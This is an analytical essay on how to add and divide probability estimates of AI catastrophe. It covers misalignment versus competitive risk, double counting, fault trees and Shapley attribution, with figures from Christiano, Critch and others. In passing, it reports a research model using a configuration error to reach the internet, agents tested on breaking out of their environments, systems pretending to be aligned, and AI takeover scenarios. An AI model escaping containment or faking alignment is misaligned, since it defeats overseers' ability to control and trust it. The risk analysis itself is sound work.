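Anthropic gave competition as the reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

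Anthropic changed its written promise because of what it expected competitors to do. This is good evidence that rivalry weakened the promise, but weaker evidence that rivalry made any particular model less safe, since Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the same words.

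In August, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI cited its AI agents' involvement in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

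OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

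OpenAI paused twice even though competitors were still developing new models in August and September. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no AI company could slow down alone without regulation, which was too strong if taken literally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an obvious danger can make slowing down the more profitable choice, which is one explanation for why a race does not always remove safeguards.

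But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and they followed incidents that the companies had already noticed. Another break-in might have done OpenAI more harm than an 11-day delay. It could face a much harder choice if it needed to stop for a year while a rival was about to release a better system. We also don't know whether it would have paused for longer if it had no rivals.

None of these cases ended in catastrophe, so they also cannot show how often weaker safeguards lead to one. A system that conceals its faults well might never cause the kind of incident that prompts a pause. Outsiders usually hear about the pauses that companies announce, but not about those that managers considered and rejected. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that rivalry reduces safety less automatically than the race model implies, but she would still have to guess how much less.

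### How much dependence changes the total

An invented example shows how a fairly strong dependence between the two risks affects their combined total. Competition is equally likely to be intense or mild. In each case there is some chance of a misalignment catastrophe and some chance of a separate competitive one, such as a war between states with obedient AI systems. Each figure is the probability that the catastrophe would happen if the other did not happen first. Within each row, where the level of competition is fixed, the two are independent.

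| Competition | Misalignment catastrophe | Separate competitive catastrophe | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| Mild | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Overall | 17.5% | 11% | 25.5% |

If competition is intense, the probability of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the probability of at least one is 44%. If competition is mild, the probability of at least one is 6.9%. The correct total is the average of the two, about 25.5%.

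Adding the overall figures gives 28.5%. Assuming that the two risks are independent overall gives 26.6% (1 − 0.825 × 0.89). Both estimates are too high because the risks are concentrated in worlds with intense competition. They therefore occur together more often than they would if they were independent, which leaves more worlds with neither.

The two risks are far from independent. If we learned that a misalignment catastrophe was going to happen, the probability that competition was intense would rise from 50% to about 86%, and the probability of the competitive catastrophe from 11% to about 17%. Yet assuming independence overstates the total by only 1.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error in almost any real estimate of AI risk.

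Counting mixed scenarios twice can cause a much larger error. Suppose the 11% included 8 percentage points from scenarios in which companies rushed to release misaligned systems that later took control. The 17.5% for misalignment already includes those scenarios, so the correct total would be at most 20.5%, but adding the two figures would give 28.5%. This error of at least 8 points is about seven times as large as the error from ignoring dependence.

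Dependence matters more when the risks are larger and vary more with the state of competition. If intense competition brought a 90% chance of one catastrophe and an 80% chance of the other, with the mild figures unchanged, the correct total would be about 52%, whereas assuming independence would give 69%. A forecaster with estimates that high should consider what the two risks have in common before combining them.

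### When several safeguards have to fail

The total above is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. A developer that relies on several layers of protection wants to know the chance that all of them fail, and dependence can greatly change that number. Dung and Mai give an example with ten alignment methods, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, and ten methods protect no better than one.

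Even partial dependence can remove most of the benefit of using several methods. Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and that this defeats all ten methods. Even if the failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that every method fails is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times the figure for independent failures.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see how far the techniques might share weaknesses. Three of the cheapest techniques train a system using people's ratings of its answers, another AI system's ratings, or guidance from a weaker supervisor. All three can fail if systems learn early to deceive, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if systems behave dangerously in situations unlike those in training. A company could use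 all three and still have little protection against any of these problems.

Other techniques avoid more of the shared weaknesses but cost more. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to fund it because they risk falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to do so. If they are right, competition can weaken safety even when companies keep the same number of safeguards, because it favors cheap ones that fail together.

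Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They judged whether each weakness applies to each technique but did not estimate how often the techniques would fail together, so their comparison cannot quantify the dependence between failures. They also found a promising combination of techniques. Having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge could expose deception, and adjusting a system's internal representations of concepts such as honesty could address most of the weaknesses that remain. Nobody yet knows whether developers can combine the two in practice.

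Sienicki and Sienicki note that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one may also rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. A government too weak to inspect AI companies may also be too weak to restore food and power supplies after a disaster. An analyst who separately estimates the chance that prevention fails and the chance that recovery fails, then multiplies them, will probably underestimate the chance that both fail.

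## Adding sub-estimates into a total

Overlap can distort a total much more than dependence does, so anyone adding several estimates should look for shared scenarios first. A safe order of work is:

1. Fix one outcome and one period for the total.
2. Restate each number as an event that either happens or does not.
3. Find the scenarios that belong to more than one event.
4. Choose a rule that gives each of those scenarios to exactly one event, so that the events become disjoint.
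5. Add the probabilities.
6. State which catastrophes the total leaves out.

Mistakes often occur before any estimates are added. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write that Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and Ord's book came out in 2020, so the period runs to about 2120. Adding the one in six to someone else's extinction estimate would mix two outcomes.

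Before adding a conditional estimate, such as Bensinger's, the reader has to multiply it by the probability of its conditions. Adjusting for different time periods is harder, because no formula converts a risk up to 2070 into a risk up to 2100. The reader has to guess how much risk falls between 2070 and 2100, or use only estimates with the same end date.

### The addition formula and its bounds

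For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the scenarios they share, and subtracting P(A and B) corrects this. In the four-cell example, 12% for misalignment plus 11% for competition minus 8% for mixed scenarios gives 15%. The formula works whether or not the events are dependent, so a reader who knows the overlap can subtract it and skip the fourth step.

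Most authors do not publish the overlap, but a reader can still set bounds on the total. It is at least the larger of the two estimates, because it covers both kinds of catastrophe, and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is higher. For estimates of 12% and 11%, the total is between 12% and 23%. It would be 12% if every catastrophe that needed competition also needed misalignment, and 23% if none did.

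Even a rough guess about the overlap narrows this range. P(A and B) equals P(A) multiplied by P(B given A), the probability that a catastrophe that needed misalignment also needed competition. If a reader puts that probability between a half and five-sixths, the overlap is between 6% and 10%, and the total is between 13% and 17%.

With three causes, subtracting the overlaps between pairs removes too much. Suppose an analyst also estimates organizational failure, such as directors overruling their engineers. It contributes to 2 of the 4 points in the misalignment-only row, 1 of the 3 points in the competition-only row and 5 of the 8 mixed points, for a total of 8%. The three estimates add up to 31%. The pairs overlap by 8% (misalignment and competition), 7% (misalignment and organization) and 6% (competition and organization). Subtracting all three overlaps leaves 10%, which is too low because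 scenarios involving all three causes were counted three times and then subtracted three times. Those scenarios account for 5%, and adding them back gives the correct total of 15%.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano answered several versions of the question of how likely AI is to lead to a really bad outcome. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete.

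| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build does so some day | 7% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover, within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, in the same period | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way, in the same period | 15% |

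Christiano adds 22% for takeover (15% plus 7%), 9% for deaths without a takeover and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia. This gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of building powerful AI. The three parts do not overlap because each excludes the ones before it. He leaves out the 11% for deaths in a takeover because the 22% already covers them.

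His two best-known figures are 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for the death of most humans. The 20% is made up of 11% with a takeover and 9% without one. Adding 22% and 20% gives 42%, but this counts the 11% twice, so the probability of a takeover or mass death is 31%. A reader who didn't know the 11% could conclude only that the answer was between 22% and 42%.

The 46% total covers only 10 years, but it includes the 7% for takeovers that happen "some day further down the line". If none of those takeovers happened within 10 years, the total would be 39%. Christiano treats all his numbers as rough, so the mismatch may not matter to him, but a reader comparing the 46% with another 10-year estimate could be off by up to 7 points.

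The name of the outcome also tends to change when others cite an estimate. Growiec and Prettner list Christiano among the experts whose p(doom) is about 50%, and say that p(doom) typically means human extinction within this century. His closest 2023 figure is 46%, and much of that probability comes from futures in which most people survive.

Christiano's 46% is for an irreversibly bad future, so the remaining 54% is not all for good ones. One reader objected that a dictator might use AI to hold power for a thousand years and then lose it, which would be neither good nor irreversible. Another person replied to Christiano with estimates of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for things turning out fine and 33% for futures that fitted none of these categories. The four numbers add up to 124% because doom already includes takeover, and without takeover they add up to 100%. Some or all of the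 futures in the 33% could also be catastrophic, so the chance of doom could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

### Critch's "additional" 50%

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post, Andrew Critch gives a 35% chance that people will lose control of one of the first AGI systems and go extinct as a result. He gives an "additional" 50% chance that humanity survives that stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI, and dies out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He calls this second route industrial dehumanization because it involves industries that no longer need people, much as in his Production Web. The word "additional" indicates that the two estimates don't overlap, so they can be added to give a total of 85%.

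A commenter asked whether Critch was treating the routes as separate. Critch replied that he counts extinction under the 35% if AI systems escape control and then cause it by automating industry. He considers the loss of control the main cause in that case, because people could no longer prevent the outcome. The additional 50% covers only worlds where no such loss occurs. He had hoped that the word "additional" made this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint".

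The 50% is therefore more pessimistic than it seems. Humanity escapes the first route in 65% of all cases and dies by the second in 50% of all cases, so if it escapes the first, its chance of dying by industrial dehumanization is 50/65, or about 77%. A reader who mistook the 50% for this conditional probability would multiply it by 65% to get 32.5%, for a total risk of 67.5%. That would put humanity's chance of survival at 32.5% instead of 15%.

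An "additional" risk figure also can't be added to someone else's estimate of the first risk. Suppose someone puts loss of control at 15% instead of Critch's 35% but agrees with Critch about what happens if it is avoided. Adding Critch's additional 50% to 15% gives 65%, which is too low. Critch's figures imply that about 77% (50/65) of worlds that avoid loss of control fail later. With 85% of worlds now avoiding it, the total is about 80%, only about 5 points below Critch's 85% even though the first risk is 20 points lower.

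Critch puts 80% of each route's probability inside a particular window. For loss of control, 28 percentage points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, 40 points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. Together, the windows contain 68 points. In the comments, he gives about an 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050, which is consistent only if nearly all of the 17 points outside the windows also involve extinction by then.

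Critch's total leaves no room for other catastrophes, because he gives the remaining 15% to survival. The same commenter thought that if people solved the control problem, somebody's deliberate or accidental use of powerful technology would probably kill everyone before industrial dehumanization could. Anyone who agrees has to move part of Critch's 50% to that risk or raise the total. The sum is valid, but the 50% isn't simply an estimate of competitive risk, because Critch attributes much of it to people who accept machines as humanity's successors and whose AI systems may obey them perfectly.

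### Counting the catastrophe that comes first

Critch's rule works for any number of routes. List the catastrophes in an order, and for each one estimate the probability that it happens given that none of the earlier ones has. For two routes, the total is

P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

With Critch's figures, the total is 35% plus 65% × 77%, or 85%. Nothing is counted twice, because the second term includes B only in worlds where A does not happen.

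To put slow catastrophes in order, a forecaster needs a rule for dating them. Critch dates them by when extinction becomes inevitable, which can be years before the last death. Suppose companies become too entrenched to stop in 2032, and in 2035 a misaligned system seizes control and kills everyone. This counts as industrial dehumanization under Critch's rule, but as loss of control if the forecaster uses the date of the deaths. The total is the same either way, as long as the forecaster applies the same rule to every scenario.

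A forecaster considering one danger at a time usually estimates how likely it would be if nothing else intervened, which is higher than the probability that it comes first. One forum essay rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as a race between AI catastrophe, unrelated catastrophes and a complete solution to alignment. The essay used inputs from a small, informal survey and simulated the race thousands of times, recording which event came first. This lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The size of the drop depends on the survey and on the assumption that alignment is solved all at once, but the direction makes sense because an AI catastrophe cannot follow a complete solution.

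Ordering by time separates catastrophes but not the causes of a single catastrophe. If a company releases its system because a rival is weeks away, and the release causes a disaster, the date of the disaster doesn't determine whether it counts as misalignment or competition. Classifying it requires one of the labeling rules or a separate category for mixed scenarios.

### Fault trees

Engineers who study how an aircraft or a chemical plant could fail often draw a fault tree. They put the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below, joined at gates. Any one of the causes is enough at an OR gate, while all of them have to occur at an AND gate.

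Drawn this way, the four-cell example has an OR gate just below the catastrophe, with three branches: misalignment only (4%), competition only (3%) and mixed scenarios (8%). The mixed branch needs an AND gate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leading developer has a misaligned system, a 50% chance that rivalry then leads it to release the system, and an 80% chance that the released system permanently takes control. Multiplying these probabilities gives 8%.

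Each of these figures has to be conditional on the ones before it. If rushed releases are less common overall, at 40%, an analyst who used that figure instead of the conditional one would get 6.4%. Ignoring positive dependence makes the result too low at an AND gate, as with layers of safeguards, and too high at an OR gate.

A simpler tree with one branch for misalignment (12%) and another for competition (11%) is wrong because it counts the mixed scenarios twice. Assuming that the branches are independent barely helps. It lowers the total from 23% to 1 − (0.88 × 0.89), or 21.7%, which is still well above 15%. The assumption fails because the two copies of a mixed scenario always happen together.

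The inputs to an AND gate do not have to be catastrophes themselves. *Compound existential risk*, a reference entry on risks that consist of several events together, gives the example of climate change. It might pose a small existential risk by itself, and it might also raise international tensions, which could set off an AI race. In a fault tree, climate change would appear once on its own branch and once as an input to an AND gate. Competitive pressure is often only an input to an AND gate. If a forecaster gives a 90% probability to companies racing and 11% to catastrophes that require the race, only the 11% belongs in a sum of catastrophe probabilities.

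### How published models build a total

Growiec and Prettner combine both kinds of gate in one equation. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and calculate

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within a chosen period, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. p₃ is the probability that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the probability that, if it starts out aligned, it cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. The two products describe different paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The paths do not overlap, because the factor (1 − p₃) limits the later path to systems that were aligned at first.

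If all four probabilities are 50%, the paths contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, or about 19% together. Leaving out the factor (1 − p₃) would give 25%. In one of their more pessimistic illustrations, with values of 90%, 95%, 90% and 90%, the correct total is 85%, and the same mistake would give an impossible probability of 154%.

The equation counts each mixed scenario once but doesn't show which scenarios are mixed. In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner say that people may hand over decisions to withstand competitive pressure, or AI may take control to pursue its own goals. Competition therefore affects p₂ and misalignment affects p₃, but the equation doesn't give a separate total for either. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and conclude that the true risk is higher. Since they also assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, their total excludes a nuclear war between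 states whose AI systems remain obedient.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts instead from four ways humanity might survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper then multiplies the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

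This method makes some arguments about classification unnecessary. Suppose people ban powerful AI without realizing that scientific barriers would have stopped it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues say it does not matter which story this case is counted under, because they consider a ban only in worlds where the science succeeds. Similarly, a forecaster could estimate the total risk without deciding whether a mixed scenario should be classified as misalignment.

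Growiec and Prettner add up the probabilities of different paths to catastrophe, so their estimate is too low if a path is missing. Cappelen and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each way of surviving fails, which makes their estimate too high if they leave out a way to survive. They suggest an extra category for other survival stories.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a structure without numbers. Because their pathways overlap, they do not try to add them. Instead they split the total by whether a civilization-scale catastrophe happens along the way:

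P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that, after a catastrophe, humanity still avoids every existential outcome. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 70% give a 6% chance of an existential outcome following a catastrophe. If there is also a 4% chance that people gradually lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 10%. Adding the two figures doesn't double count, even if their causes interact, because the first covers only cases with a catastrophe and the second only cases without one.

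Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a policy only by Q, the chance that humanity would recover if a catastrophe occurred. Suppose new safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, mostly by preventing disasters from which humanity would have recovered. The chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe falls only from 6% to 5%. Q therefore drops from 70% to 50%, which could be misread as humanity becoming worse at recovering, even though the total risk has fallen.

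| Source | What the total covers | How it avoids double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An irreversibly ruined future within 10 years of powerful AI, apart from the later takeovers | Each part excludes the earlier ones |
| Critch | Human extinction | Loss of control takes priority |
| Growiec and Prettner | Extinction or permanent disempowerment after an AI takeover | The later path requires initial alignment |
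| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy over a few thousand years | Each way to survive assumes that the earlier ones failed |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | Outcomes with and without a catastrophe are separate |

Nobody should average these totals, because they count different outcomes, as the second column shows. For example, an AI system might rule the world but leave people free in their personal lives. Christiano would count this as a takeover, but Cappelen and colleagues exclude it.

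### Ord on combining risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord combines the risk from AI with other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote to find the book's weaknesses, praises his mathematical treatment of how several risks form a total and credits him with showing some counterintuitive results.

The value of reducing one risk depends on the size of the others. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, of 20% and 1%. Its chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.99 points, while eliminating the smaller one raises it by only 0.80 points, because people saved from the smaller risk are more likely to die from the larger one. Ord notes in an appendix that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

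Adding also works better for small risks. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of Ord's one-in-six total risk. If AI carries a 10% risk and all other dangers are independent of it, those dangers would need a combined risk of about 7.4% to bring the total to 16.7%. Adding the two risks would give 17.4%, which is less than one point too high. A catastrophe that fits two sources still has to be counted under only one, as with the forecasting tournament's separate estimates for AI and nuclear weapons.

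Ord also distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without being direct existential threats. Competitive pressure is often a risk factor, so, like other inputs to an AND gate, it should not be added to the total separately.

### Whether such rough numbers deserve this care

A skeptic could reply that double counting doesn't matter because the numbers are guesses, as the people who give them often say. Ord meant his estimates to show the right order of magnitude, and Christiano tells readers to treat his as having "0.5 significant figures". He might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. "A Critique of The Precipice" finds no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and its writers could not agree on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none.

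For a single estimate, the error from double counting can be smaller than the forecaster's own uncertainty. Adding Christiano's 22% and 20% overstates the union by 11 points, but his answers can move 16 or 17 points in either direction from day to day. Carlsmith's 5% moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In the four-cell example, 23% and 15% have the same order of magnitude. Someone who only wants to know whether the risk is above 1% can ignore the overlap.

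Double counting always pushes the total up, whereas a forecaster's mood can push it either way. Suppose 100 forecasters have independent errors of about 20 percentage points each. Averaging their answers reduces the typical error to about 2 points. But if they all count the same 8% twice, the average will still be about 8 points too high, however many forecasters are added. Real forecasters' other errors won't cancel as fully as in this example, because they read the same arguments.

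The error also grows with the number of causes that include the same scenario. A scenario with a probability of 8% adds 8 excess percentage points to the total if it appears under two causes, and 24 if it appears under four. A longer, seemingly more thorough list of dangers can therefore produce a less accurate total.

Checking the arithmetic takes much less work than improving the estimates themselves. Cappelen and colleagues describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each of four survival stories between a 5% and a 25% chance, and they report a risk of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴). That 8-point error is easy to correct, but years of research might not settle whether alignment has a 5% or a 25% chance of success. Correct arithmetic does not make the inputs more precise, so a reader who started with rough guesses should still round the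 result, for example to "between 10% and 20%".

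## Dividing a total between misalignment and competition

How much of a total, such as the 15% in the four-cell example, is due to competition depends on what "due to" means. It can mean the risk that would disappear without competition or competition's fair share of the blame, so more than one answer is correct.

### Removing one cause at a time

Completely solving misalignment, with nothing else changed, would prevent 12 of the 15 points, or 80%. Ending competitive pressure instead would prevent 11, or 73%. Both shares are correct, and they add up to 153% because either remedy would prevent the 8 points of mixed scenarios.

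Epidemiologists faced the same problem decades ago. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which a disease begins when a complete set of conditions is present. Each condition is a component cause, and the complete set is a sufficient cause, which textbooks often draw as a pie with one slice per component. Removing any component stops that set from causing the disease, although a different set still might. Rothman's definition of a cause, which *Educational note* quotes, includes anything that "initiates or permits" the events leading to an effect, alone or together with other causes. In a mixed scenario, competition usually permits the catastrophe. Fear of a rival leads the company to release the system, although the rival didn't give the system its wrong goals.

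*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates the model with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 per 100,000 who only smoke, 3 per 100,000 who only drink and 12 per 100,000 who do both. If smoking and drinking cause these differences, people who do both would have had 3 cases if they hadn't smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. They would have had 4 if they hadn't drunk, so drinking accounts for 8, or 67%. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only drinking and 6 needed both. The two shares add up to 142% because each includes those 6 cases.

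With more component causes, the sum can grow without limit. Rothman and Greenland recall an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that too little was left for work. The 40% may have been too high, but the objection was invalid because one case of cancer can have several of these causes. It is the same mistake to reason that if misalignment accounts for 80% of AI risk, competition can account for at most 20%.

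A factor's share also depends on how common the factors it combines with are. Suppose alignment research prevents three-quarters of the catastrophes that need misalignment, so that the misalignment-only row falls from 4% to 1% and the mixed row from 8% to 2%. The total is now 6%. Ending competition would prevent 5 percentage points instead of 11, but competition's share has risen from 73% to 83%, even though competition is no fiercer.

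### When either cause would have been enough

The four-cell example leaves out catastrophes that would have happened with either factor alone. A misaligned system might, for instance, take control in 2035 after a release that had nothing to do with rivals. If the system had been aligned, two hostile states with obedient AI systems would have fought a war in 2036 that killed everyone. Solving either problem alone would still have left the other catastrophe. If a cause's share is the amount of risk that removing it would eliminate, each cause has a share of zero, although solving both problems would have saved everyone.

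Philosophers and lawyers often call such outcomes overdetermined. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, prefer "redundant" and warn that removal can understate the effect of a true cause or make it look as if it had none. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, points out that removal gives Newton and Leibniz zero credit each for calculus, since either would have invented it without the other, even though both clearly contributed.

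Adding 5 percentage points of redundant catastrophes, which either factor could have caused by itself, brings the example's total to 20%. Solving misalignment still prevents 12 points and ending competition still prevents 11, so their shares fall to 60% and 55%. Both shares now understate how often the factor is dangerous, because they leave out the 5 points it could have caused alone.

The end date of an estimate affects these shares too. Gatto and Campbell distinguish cases where an exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did from cases where it was necessary for the disease to occur at all during the study. Solving misalignment delays the imagined catastrophe by a year, which counts as preventing it in an estimate that ends in 2035 but not in one that runs to 2100.

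Redundancy is more common when two routes to disaster share a component. In one of Gatto and Campbell's calculations, two sufficient causes of a disease together depend on three separate components besides the exposure, each present in 40% of people. Both causes are complete in 6.4% of exposed people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the causes share a component, so that only two components are needed besides the exposure, both are complete in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Weak government could be a shared component for AI, since it would leave the world open to both a takeover and a war.

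Two causes can overlap even when their shares add up to exactly 100%. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people exposed to two hazards. Either hazard alone would make the first person ill, but only both together would make the second ill. Removing either hazard prevents one of the two illnesses, so each hazard has a share of 50%. The shares would be the same if each hazard had harmed a different person. An analyst who finds that misalignment and competition each account for half the risk therefore can't rule out an overlap between them.

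Redundant causes can also mislead people about how much they understand. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, estimates attribute about 25% of breast cancer to the major known risk factors, and people have concluded that the other 75% has no known cause. But a known factor may have caused some of those other cases, even if something else would have caused them later.

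### Sharing the blame with the Shapley value

Someone who wants shares that add up to 100% can use the Shapley value, the formula from game theory that Critch mentioned. A factor's Shapley value is the amount of risk its removal prevents, averaged over every possible order of removing the factors. Two factors can be removed in only two orders.

| Order of removal | Points credited to misalignment | Points credited to competition | Total |
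|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, then competition | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Competition, then misalignment | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Misalignment gets 8 of the 15 points (53%) and competition gets 7 (47%). This gives each factor the points that need it alone plus half of the mixed 8. Sempere lists the method's attractive properties: the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit. The 5 redundant points would also split equally, at 2.5 each.

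Epidemiologists use the same idea and call it the "average attributable fraction". The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of risk factors. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) studies ten risk factors for stroke, which can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so it averages over a random sample of them.

In his argument with Christiano, Critch used the formula to explain his claim that if humanity is on course to survive, it will be "mostly because of" technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance rather than on alignment. He was assigning credit for survival, but the same calculation can assign blame for a catastrophe. When there are only two factors, the Shapley value always ranks them in the same order as removal does. In the four-cell example, misalignment leads by one point under both methods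 (12 to 11 and 8 to 7), because catastrophes that need misalignment alone have a probability of 4% and those that need competition alone have a probability of 3%. Someone who accepted that example but thought competition mattered more would have to move probability between those two rows, because enlarging the mixed row would raise both factors equally.

The equal split of mixed scenarios is a convention, and Rothman and Greenland would probably object to it. They describe a strain of chickens whose legs turn yellow only if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and attributes the color to genes. Another farmer, who owns only that strain and feeds the birds different kinds of corn, attributes it to diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that no reasonable method can divide the cause between genes and diet. The Shapley value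 would assign half to each, which may be a fair way to share credit but adds no information about what causes the color. It also can't show which factor mattered more in a mixed catastrophe, where both failures were necessary.

The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, a government spends $60 million vaccinating people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets about 45,000. The shares in the AI example also change if the analyst adds organizational failure as a third cause, using the overlaps from earlier and keeping the same view of every scenario. Misalignment's credit falls from 8 points to about 6.2 and competition's from 7 to about 5.7, while organizational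 failure gets about 3.2.

Another assumption is that removing one factor leaves the others unchanged. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of diet, which affects blood pressure as well as stroke. After people improve their diet, fewer of them have high blood pressure, so treating it prevents fewer strokes. Solving alignment could instead increase competitive risk if people handed more decisions to systems they trusted. Suppose this raised the competition-only row from 3% to 5%. Removing misalignment first would then prevent 10 points and leave 5 for competition, while the other order would still give 11 to competition and 4 to misalignment. The averages would become 7 for misalignment and 8 for competition, so a 2-point change is enough to reverse the ranking.

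### Treating competition as a risk factor

Ord's idea of a risk factor, which he took from research on global health, offers a way to avoid dividing the total. Doctors can sort deaths by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks. They can also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, without listing smoking as a disease.

Ord's own example is war between great powers. He thinks removing the prospect of such a war this century might eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so the reduction would be up to 1.7 percentage points, which he considers comparable to or larger than all natural risks combined.

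In the four-cell example, this approach starts with a list of disasters sorted by what happens. Suppose takeovers by misaligned systems account for 12%, wars between states with obedient AI systems for 1%, and gradual loss of influence to obedient systems for 2%. These add up to 15%, with each mixed scenario counted once, as a takeover. The analyst then estimates the same list for a world without competitive pressure, where takeovers fall to 4% and the other two disappear. Competition therefore raises the total from 4% to 15% and triples the risk of a takeover. Its effect is 11 points, the same as in the removal calculation, but readers are unlikely to add it to the 15% when it is presented this way.

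The approach works less well for the 3 points that need no misalignment. A reader who hears that competition is "only" a risk factor may assume that it matters only because it makes misaligned systems more dangerous, and that solving alignment would make it harmless. Wars appear on most lists of existential risks, but a gradual loss of influence to obedient systems is easy to leave off. If competition has no category of its own, the 2 points for that loss may not be counted anywhere, and the total would then be 13%. An analyst who treats competition as a risk factor therefore still needs a separate entry for disasters that competition causes without misalignment.

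### Benefits that can't be added

Suppose an alignment institute and a treaty organization apply to the same foundation. The institute offers to prevent 12 percentage points of risk by solving misalignment, and the treaty organization offers to prevent 11 by ending competitive pressure. Both can truthfully claim the 8 mixed points, so a foundation that added the two figures would count those points twice and expect to prevent 23 points of risk when the total is 15.

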